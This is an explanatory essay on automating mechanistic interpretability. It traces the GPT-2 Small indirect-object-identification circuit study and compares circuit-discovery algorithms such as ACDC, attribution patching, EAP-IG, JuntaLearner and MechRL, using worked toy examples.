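# Automating mechanistic interpretability and its effect on safety and capability research

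## What an interpretability study involves and which steps can be automated

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedures the network learns. A researcher therefore starts with a trained network, picks something it does, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and looks for the parts responsible and the algorithm they carry out together. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling that behaviour more precisely.

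People did most of the early interpretability work by hand. Search algorithms now do one part of it, and language models have begun to attempt another. Following a single study from start to finish is the easiest way to see which parts these are and how much work remains. The study that later researchers have repeated most often examines GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

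### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small, like most current language models, is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token that might come next a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Many later studies follow the account of a transformer's interior that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave. Each token position has its own long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The stream does no processing. Layers read from it and add their results back into it:

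$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \text{(outputs of the attention heads in layer } i) + \text{(output of the MLP in layer } i)$$

An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each head's attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, determines where it takes information from, and separate matrices determine what it copies. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token's stream separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

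Because every unit adds its output to the same stream, a head in the tenth layer can directly read what a head in the first layer wrote. Researchers represent this as a computational graph in which the units are nodes and an edge connects two units wherever one's output reaches the other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) searched a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims produces a particular behaviour.

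A study could use smaller units than heads and whole MLP layers. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP layer, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues trace this finding, called polysemanticity, through both artificial and biological networks. It can arise when, for example, one concept sets neuron A to 2 and neuron B to 1, while another sets A to 1 and B to 2. Neuron A is hard to interpret alone because it responds to both concepts, but the pair of values distinguishes them. Each concept corresponds to a direction across neurons, and a direction that represents one recognisable concept is called a feature. To find features, researchers train additional models such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, but their roles are sometimes interpretable on a narrow enough set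 of prompts, and the GPT-2 study depended on that.

### Patching one pair of prompts

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) investigates how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

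They measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

A head that is active on such a sentence may be doing something unrelated to the answer, so researchers use activation patching to test which heads affect it. The method needs a clean prompt, here the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt with the same grammar but no right answer, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every head's output, then runs it on the clean prompt and records the logit difference. In a third run, again on the clean prompt, the researcher replaces one head's output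 with the stored value from the corrupted prompt and lets the rest of the model run. If the logit difference falls, say from 3.5 to 1.5, that head was carrying information the answer depended on. If it stays at 3.5, the model could do without whatever the head contributed.

The swap can also go the other way, placing a clean value into a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first direction as a test of whether a unit is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

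Patching a head's whole output changes everything downstream of it, so the result mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised a narrower version called path patching. It holds the other heads at their clean values and sends the corrupted signal along only one chosen route, so it tests an edge of the graph rather than a node.

### The circuit that people found

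The team worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs, and found three heads for which this sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. The team guessed that these heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed name tokens through the heads' copying matrices. The same name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The patching also identified two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

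Something had to steer the Name Movers to "Mary" and away from "John". Patching the routes into the part of each Name Mover that sets its attention pointed to four earlier heads, which the team named S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). These turned out to send two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first occurred. To pull the signals apart, the researchers built a set of special datasets in which one or both were reversed or scrambled. They could then approximate the logit difference as

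$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is an unrelated one. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

Another round of patching traced the position signal to its source. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction Heads detect the repeated name indirectly, by attending to the token just after the first "John". They depend on Previous Token Heads, which have copied information about "John" onto that token.

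The team then disabled all the Name Movers to check whether this explanation was complete. The logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, previously inactive, took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Patching each Name Mover alone would not have revealed them.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. With every other head disabled, it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure called faithfulness. The MLP layers stay active in this test and the circuit does not explain them, although the model fails at the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

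All this work was for one grammatical construction in a model far smaller than the leading ones even in 2022. Each round of the search required a sweep of patching, an inspection of attention patterns, and then an experiment designed for the newly found heads. The paper has five authors, and they still skipped some planned checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. Other circuits have taken similar effort. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such analysis has typically required "substantial time and the involvement of multiple researchers".

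### The workflow, and who does each step

Conmy and colleagues reviewed the IOI study and several like it and noticed that the researchers had all used much the same method. They described it as a three-step workflow that produces a circuit, after which someone has to explain what the circuit's parts do.

| Step | In the IOI study | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric | Sentences from 15 templates, matched sentences with three random names, logit difference | People |
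| Choose the units of the graph | Attention heads, taken separately at each token position | People |
| Patch repeatedly to isolate a subgraph | Path patching backwards from the logits | Search algorithms |
| Explain what the parts do | Attention patterns, copying tests, special datasets | People; agents attempt it |

The third step is well suited to automation because it consists of many near-identical experiments, each yielding a number that a program can compare with a threshold. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, does this by deleting edges whose removal barely changes the output. They aimed to automate the step fully but concluded that they had not quite succeeded. ACDC tended to miss the Negative Name Movers, because a search for heads that improve the model's performance has trouble finding heads that reduce it. Its results also varied considerably with the choice of metric and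 settings.

Results also varied with the corrupted prompts, so a human decision from the first step affects the automated one. Wang and colleagues had met the same problem when working by hand. They disabled a head by replacing its output with an average over many sentences. An average over IOI sentences would have kept useful information, such as the fact that *some* name occurs twice, so they averaged over the three-name sentences instead. A search algorithm given badly chosen corrupted prompts will still return a subgraph, so someone has to notice that the comparison was wrong.

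The explaining step is harder to turn into a procedure, and researchers have tried using interpretability agents for it. These are language models that choose and run experiments, then write up an explanation. In Haklay and colleagues' system, the agent receives 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposes a few hypotheses, runs experiments such as patching with prompts it wrote itself, and revises the hypotheses based on the results, using about 14 tool calls on average. Its explanations were fairly close to the published human ones but did not consistently match them. A person had already chosen the task, and the circuit came from earlier papers.

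A language model could probably do the first two steps as well, at least to the extent of proposing behaviours and writing templates. But these steps involve a different kind of judgement, about whether a behaviour is worth understanding and whether heads are fine-grained enough to show how it works. Conmy and colleagues add that researchers repeat the whole process, with a slightly different dataset or different units each time, until the explanation satisfies them, and the workflow has no metric for when it should.

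### One step and the whole of the research

A faster algorithm for the third step speeds up the whole study by less than it speeds up that step. For example, if patching took 60 hours of a 100-hour study, an algorithm that did it instantly would leave 40 hours of work. The study would run two and a half times as fast, and no further improvement in patching would shorten it. Explaining the results may even take longer, because a faster search produces more circuits to explain.

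Automation also makes some studies possible that nobody would do by hand. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an algorithm to extract 75 circuits from five models, with three independent runs for each condition, to see whether circuits differ between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. The researchers chose the question and the task, and devised the tests of what the differences meant.

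Researchers also still validate automated methods against circuits found by hand. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) argue in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of university course notes, that ACDC became well known less for its algorithm, whose results they call relatively poor, than for the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and checked against circuits found by people. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, validates six search algorithms by comparing the heads they select in GPT-2 Small with the groups that Wang and colleagues named, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) scores competing methods by the share of the IOI circuit they recover. Progress in automation is therefore still measured partly by agreement with an analysis of one sentence pattern that five people did four years earlier. Conmy and colleagues warned that the IOI circuit probably includes superfluous edges and lacks some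 important ones.

To automate all of the research, a system would also have to choose the behaviours to study, notice when its own dataset had produced misleading results, follow up surprises like the Backup Name Movers, and produce conclusions that people could rely on without redoing the work. Whether this would speed up safety research, capability research or both is an open question. Wang and colleagues cite the argument that interpretability is critical to deploying advanced systems safely. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for dangerous behaviour among the field's aims, along with better training and inference. Conmy and colleagues observed in 2023 that mechanistic understanding had already helped researchers design better architectures. An improvement in capabilities that results from research meant for safety is called a capability externality. Nothing in the workflow prevents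 one, because a circuit diagram is equally useful for improving a model's capabilities and its safety.

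## Algorithms that search for circuits

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. Later algorithms find circuits with trainable masks, gradients or a trained policy. All of these algorithms take a computational graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts and a metric, and return a subgraph. They often return different subgraphs for the same behaviour, for reasons that a network with three edges can illustrate.

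Suppose that edges $a$, $b$ and $c$ lead straight to the output, and that the metric is

$$m = 2a + \min(1,\; b + c).$$

Every edge carries the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the intact network scores 3 and the fully corrupted network scores 0. Edge $a$ contributes 2 by itself. Edges $b$ and $c$ are substitutes, since either one alone contributes 1 and both together still contribute only 1. A good explanation of this network would include all three edges and mention that $b$ and $c$ can replace each other.

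### Testing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues define ACDC using the full graph $G$, the subgraph $H$ under construction, and a threshold $\tau$ that the researcher sets.

1. Let $H$ be a copy of $G$.
2. Order the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next node and go through the edges that enter it.
4. For each of these edges, build a trial graph $H_{\text{new}}$, identical to $H$ except that the edge now carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
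5. If $D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$, delete the edge by making $H_{\text{new}}$ the new $H$. Otherwise keep it.
6. Move to the next node, and return $H$ after the last one.

The quantity in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the subgraph gives it $q_t$, the divergence is $\sum_t p_t \log(p_t/q_t)$. It is 0 when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. A researcher can use it without specifying right and wrong answers, so it works for any behaviour that consists of predicting the next token.

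ACDC works backwards from the output, which lets it remove whole branches. Once a head has no remaining path to the output, corrupting the edges that enter it changes nothing, so ACDC deletes those edges too.

Step 5 compares the trial graph with the current $H$, which may already have lost many edges, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. In the three-edge network, let a fall in $m$ stand in for a rise in KL divergence, and set $\tau$ to 0.5. Deleting $a$ would lower $m$ by 2, so $a$ stays. Deleting $b$ leaves $m$ unchanged, because $c$ still supplies the full 1, so $b$ goes. Deleting $c$ would now lower $m$ by 1, so $c$ stays, and the circuit is $\{a, c\}$. If the algorithm had tested $c$ before $b$, it would have returned $\{a, b\}$. Both circuits score the full 3, but neither shows that $b$ and $c$ are redundant.

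Order also mattered in a real model. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, in a two-layer transformer, they got better circuits by going through each layer's heads in increasing order than in the decreasing order they usually used.

### ACDC's original tests

ACDC's main result comes from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a larger two-digit number. The metric is the probability of the valid endings minus the probability of the invalid ones. The corrupted prompts use a start year ending in 01, so almost any ending is valid. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

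That result is strong on false positives but weaker on completeness, since Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit has 262 edges, about four times as many as ACDC kept.

On the IOI task, one run took eight minutes on a single GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. ACDC found a better circuit than people had on a third task, in which a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function by predicting the right argument name. Other researchers had traced this behavior to eight heads. With all the connections among those heads left in, the manual circuit has 464 edges and on average scores the wrong name above the right one, with a logit difference of −0.62. ACDC's circuit has 98 edges and a logit difference of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model.

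Each of these runs used a threshold that suited it. Conmy and colleagues also swept $\tau$ over a wide range and compared each resulting subgraph with the circuit found by hand. They summarised each sweep by the area under the curve (AUC) of correct edges against false ones, where 1 is perfect recovery and random selection gives about 0.5. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on Greater-Than. With each task's own metric, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. The 68-edge run used the Greater-Than metric, so the headline result comes from one good threshold in a setting where ACDC did poorly overall.

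The choice of replacement values mattered just as much. Replacing activations with zeros, instead of values from a corrupted prompt, cut the IOI score from 0.87 to 0.54. But on two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, zeros recovered the circuits perfectly, while corrupted values scored 0.68 and 0.20. Researchers studying an unknown circuit can't use such scores to choose between the two methods, because calculating them requires knowing the correct circuit.

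The example also shows why ACDC tends to miss the Negative Name Movers. If the model also had an edge $n$ that subtracts 0.5 from $m$, deleting $n$ would raise $m$, so a search that keeps only edges whose removal lowers $m$ would delete it at any threshold. The resulting circuit performs better than the model it is meant to explain. Some subgraphs recovered for IOI had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. KL divergence helps because it penalises changes to the predictions in either direction. Even so, ACDC recovered the Negative Name Movers only at a very low threshold, about 0.004. That run kept 443 edges, including some from heads that do not appear in Wang and colleagues' account.

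### Learning a mask

ACDC makes thousands of keep-or-delete decisions in sequence and never revisits one. Subnetwork probing makes them together. Cao, Sanh and Rush devised it in 2021 for a different purpose, finding parts of a network that hold linguistic information, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. Every component gets a mask $z$ between 0 and 1 and passes on the blend

$$z \times \text{clean value} + (1 - z) \times \text{corrupted value}.$$

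Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the masks that remain open. The model's weights stay fixed. At the end, the algorithm rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

The three-edge example illustrates how this method handles substitutes. Each edge gets a mask, and the penalty is simplified to $\lambda$ times the sum of the masks. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the best solutions have $z_a = 1$ and $z_b + z_c = 1$. Keeping $b$ and dropping $c$ gives the same penalized loss as opening each halfway, so the starting point and the rounding determine which edges remain. With $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, training closes both $b$ and $c$ and leaves only $a$. The penalty weight therefore plays much the same role as ACDC's threshold, and the researcher has to choose it the same way, by trying many values.

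Subnetwork probing came second to ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the Python task when both used KL divergence and corrupted values, but it was less sensitive to a change of metric. It also failed more often than ACDC in a control where Conmy and colleagues shuffled the induction model's weights, which destroyed the behaviour, and ran the algorithms on the shuffled model. Subnetwork probing could still find subgraphs that moved this model's predictions towards the original's, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. Optimising hundreds of masks can therefore sometimes produce a behaviour that the network did not have.

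Its masks apply to whole components, so if it keeps two heads, it also keeps every connection between them. Conmy and colleagues suggested masking edges instead. Edge Pruning, a 2024 method by Bhaskar, Wettig, Friedman and Chen, trains one mask per edge, so it can keep a head's connection to one later head and cut its connection to another. Both methods have to train their masks from scratch for every new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) set out to remove this limitation.

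### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$,

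$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input of } v)},$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The gradient gives the change in the metric per unit of change in what $v$ receives. Multiplying it by the size of the swap estimates the effect of the whole swap, on the assumption that the metric responds in a straight line.

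This saves computation because a single backward pass produces the gradient at the input of every node. A node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so the same gradient applies to every edge into that node. Scoring all 32,000 edges therefore takes only one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass. The algorithm then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher wants.

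In the three-edge network, the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$ is 2, so the score of $a$ is $(0 - 1) \times 2 = -2$ and its importance is 2. On the clean prompt, $b + c$ equals 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either edge has no effect, and both edges have a slope and score of 0. A circuit built from the edges with nonzero scores contains only $a$ and recovers 2 of the 3 points.

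Patching $b$ alone changes nothing, so a score of 0 correctly estimates the result of that experiment, and the straight-line assumption doesn't cause this problem. The experiment is uninformative because it tests each edge while its substitute is still in place. ACDC keeps one of the two edges only because it tests the second after deleting the first.

Conmy and colleagues had found the same pattern in a toy transformer with two heads feeding an "OR gate", $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so this equals $\min(1, x + y)$. ACDC kept one of the two inputs, subnetwork probing kept one input along with several unnecessary nodes, and a method using a gradient-based score kept neither input.

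The straight-line assumption does cause errors in other cases. If the second term of the example is changed to $\min(1, 2b)$, without $c$, patching $b$ changes the output by 1. The slope at the clean value is still 0, so EAP gives an essential edge a score of 0.

EAP also cannot use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. EAP takes the gradient at the unpatched model, where the divergence is 0 because the model is being compared with itself. KL divergence is never negative, so this is its minimum, and the gradient there is 0 for every edge. The same happens in the example with the squared distance from the intact score, $(m - 3)^2$. Its slope with respect to $a$ is $2(m - 3) \times 2$, which is 0 when $m = 3$, although $a$ is the most important edge in the network. Syed and colleagues therefore used logit differences and the other task-specific metrics.

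With those, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, surprisingly, since its scores were poor estimates of what patching would have shown. On the Python task the estimated and true effects correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. When they moved the values of the edges with the largest errors from clean to corrupted, the metric changed steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. They recommended using EAP to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on what remains. On the Python task, this combination beat EAP alone.

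### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the flat slopes with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers had developed for working out which input words matter to a prediction. Their version, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages the results:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input of } v)} \Bigg|_{\,x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}$$

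Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts. Unlike the text itself, embeddings can be blended in any proportion, so the model can run on an input that is, say, 40% clean and 60% corrupted.

Suppose each edge in the example has value $\alpha$ when the input is a fraction $\alpha$ clean. Then $b + c = 2\alpha$, which reaches the cap when $\alpha$ is one half. The slope for $b$ is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the average is 0.5. Edge $c$ gets the same score, and the score for $a$ is still 2. The scores add up to 3, the full difference between the clean and corrupted networks.

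| Importance of each edge | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the edge alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient at the clean prompt (EAP) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The last row uses $n = 5$, the setting Hanna and colleagues chose. Two of its five points fall in the sloping half of the path, which gives 0.4. In a real model, edges feed into other edges and the same effect passes through several of them, so edge scores do not sum to the total as neatly as they do here.

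Averaging along the path also fixes the $\min(1, 2b)$ case, where the slope is 2 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 1, the true effect of patching. It makes KL divergence usable too, since only the last point on the path is at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. The method requires one set of gradients per step, so it takes about five times as much computation as EAP, but still far less than a run for every edge.

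Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, looking for circuits that kept 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits built from exact patching scores, which both methods approximate, were still sometimes better. Like Syed and colleagues, they ranked edges by absolute score to avoid discarding those with a negative effect. They accepted that ranking by signed score would produce circuits that performed the task better.

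A score of 0.5 each for $b$ and $c$ is an improvement on 0, but the scores alone don't show whether $b$ and $c$ are substitutes or contribute independently. The network $m = 2a + 0.5b + 0.5c$ has exactly the same integrated gradients, yet removing $b$ from it always lowers $m$ by 0.5.

### Repairing the estimates

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) kept the single gradient and corrected some of its errors. They looked for false negatives, which are components that attribution patching rates as unimportant although patching them has a large effect. They identified two causes and built a fix for each into a method called AtP\*.

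One cause is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it could attend to, and converting the results into weights that sum to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change to a query or key barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to 0. A full swap may still redirect the head to another token, and the gradient misses this effect, as in the $\min(1, 2b)$ example. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the swapped query or key, takes the actual change in the weights, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

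The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's contribution to the gradient set to zero. When the zeroed layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate is the direct effect alone, 1.00. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates so that they cannot cancel each other.

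In a test on Pythia-12B, the attention fix removed most of the false negatives among attention components. GradDrop recovered a few others, but it needs one backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide what to patch first, then confirm the top candidates by actually patching them. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. In the three-edge network, a group containing both $b$ and $c$ would show an effect of 1 that no single-edge score had predicted.

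RelP, short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (Rezaei Jafari, 2025). That method passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the components at each one, under rules that can require, for instance, that the total stays constant from layer to layer. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari chose to highlight this example, and the gains were largest for MLP layers and the residual stream. In a separate test on circuits made of features, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients without the extra steps.

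*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all heads by attribution patching, computing a reliability score for each estimate, and correcting only the unreliable ones with a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes. This suits curves that bend near the clean value. It would not help with $b$ and $c$, because the function is perfectly flat around the clean point and has no curvature there.

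All these repairs bring the estimate closer to the true effect of patching one component. That effect is 0 for substitutes, so even an accurate estimate would be 0.

### Backup components and searching over sets

Real models contain substitutes, such as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit. Unlike edge $c$, these heads do little until the primary heads fail. Setting $c = 1 - b$ imitates this behavior. On the clean prompt, $b$ is now 1 and $c$ is 0, so of the two, only $b$ contributes. Corrupting $b$ switches $c$ on, which keeps $m$ at 3, so patching gives $b$ a score of 0.

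Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, connect this to preemption, a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by a simple test of what would have happened otherwise, her throw made no difference. A similar problem arises in the IOI circuit. Patching the Name Movers has an effect of 0.14 and patching their backups has an effect of 0.74, so the usual score ranks the backups above the heads they replace.

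One remedy from the same philosophical literature is to hold Billy's rock in its actual position, where it never hits the bottle, and then ask what Suzy's throw changed. For a network, this means fixing some downstream components, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call witnesses, at their clean values while patching an earlier component. With $c$ fixed at its clean value of 0, corrupting $b$ lowers $m$ from 3 to 2, so $b$ gets the correct score of 1. In the IOI circuit, averaging over many choices of witness raises the Name Movers' score to 1.16, above the backups' score of 0.60.

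Witnesses cannot help with the original example, because $c$ already carries 1 on the clean prompt and still compensates for $b$ when fixed at that value. Exposing this kind of redundancy requires corrupting both edges at once, so the algorithm has to score sets of edges. With an irrelevant edge $d$ added to the example, $b$, $c$ and $d$ all score 0 when tested singly, so the scores don't separate the useful edges from the useless one. When the algorithm corrupts every possible pair instead, the pairs containing $a$ each score 2, the pair of $b$ and $c$ scores 1, and the other two score 0. The average score is 1 for pairs containing $b$, 1 for pairs containing $c$, and only 0.67 for pairs containing $d$.

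A real model has too many sets of attention heads to test them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which ones are worth testing. It gives each head a trainable number that determines how likely the head is to enter a set. At every step, the algorithm draws several sets of a given size, patches all the heads in each set together, with or without witnesses, and adjusts the numbers to favour the heads that made the effect larger. The sets shrink in stages. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the sizes were 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. A large set has a good chance of including both a head and its backup, and the smaller sets then separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in a successful set.

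JuntaLearner's gains over simpler methods were mixed. The researchers tested three models on five tasks each and measured, among other things, how much of a behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched. On a scale that gives more credit to small circuits, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one configuration per model, while EAP averaged 0.56 and EAP-IG 0.51 when these two gradient methods ranked heads by signed score. Patching every head individually, which is supposed to fail when backups exist, averaged 0.64. Choosing a separate configuration for each task raised JuntaLearner's average to 0.67, but the researchers chose those configurations using the same scores they reported.

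Sampling sets seems to matter more than fixing witnesses. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every measure on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. Fixing all eligible witnesses made every measure worse on GPT-2 Small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it produced circuits more specific to the task but did worse on the other two measures. The theory corrects a real error in the ranking of the Name Movers, but the correction has not yet led to much better circuits overall. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage over individual patching is its speed on large models. On Llama, it took 14–16 minutes on its slowest task, while individual patching took 97 minutes.

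### Learning how to search

None of the algorithms so far uses the circuits it has already found when it is applied to a new behaviour. Khadka asked whether a network could learn to search for circuits. MechRL, published in May 2026, trains one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. The trained network is called a policy.

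For each behaviour, EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 Small's graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The policy then prunes these in steps. It receives each edge's score, layer and type, as well as the current faithfulness and the number of edges left. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges that leave one component, or stop. When it cuts several edges in one step, it picks them one by one and rescores the rest after each pick, so it can learn that removing $b$ makes $c$ indispensable.

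Khadka measured faithfulness as $f = 1 - D/D_{\text{cut}}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, and $D_{\text{cut}}$ is the same quantity with every edge cut. The reward for each step is the change in

$$\Phi = \left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - 5\,\max(0,\; f_{\text{target}} - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left. The first term grows as the circuit shrinks. The second is 0 while the circuit meets its faithfulness target and becomes a heavy penalty once it falls short.

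Khadka trained a single policy on twelve behaviours, four variations each of IOI, Greater-Than and the Python task. He then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours, including choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making verbs agree with their subjects, and naming the capital of a given country. The frozen policy reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on pronouns and 0.826 on a simple syllogism. A further 80 rounds of training on each new behaviour made the circuits smaller and, where there was room for improvement, more faithful. The syllogism circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 while its faithfulness rose to 0.92.

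The best evidence of transfer is a comparison with policies that started from random settings. Khadka trained these for 200 rounds on the same behaviours, compared with 80 for the transferred policy, and their circuits were still between 1.3 and 3.3 times as large as the transferred policy's. The transferred policy also does more than copy the EAP-IG ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not have been in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. On the six new behaviours with published circuits, the transferred policy recovered most or all of the components that people had identified, including 11 of 12 for verb agreement.

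It is worse than older methods at finding a good circuit for one behaviour. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9, with the faithfulness achieved in brackets.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
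| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Country to capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. On the tenth, capitals, it did not reach a faithfulness of 0.9 at any of the three thresholds he tried. EAP-IG needed by far the least compute, and did well when a behaviour depended on a few edges but badly when it depended on many.

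Khadka presents the learned search as a demonstration that a search procedure can transfer, and claims no saving in total compute. Training the policy took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2 Small. Each search then takes about 2,500 runs, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC. Because the policy is trained once and reused, these savings would offset the training runs after roughly a hundred behaviours. However, the circuits in the last three rows of the table also needed the extra 80 rounds, which took about 40,000 runs per behaviour, several times what ACDC used. With that step included, the learned search uses more compute than ACDC however many behaviours it is applied to.

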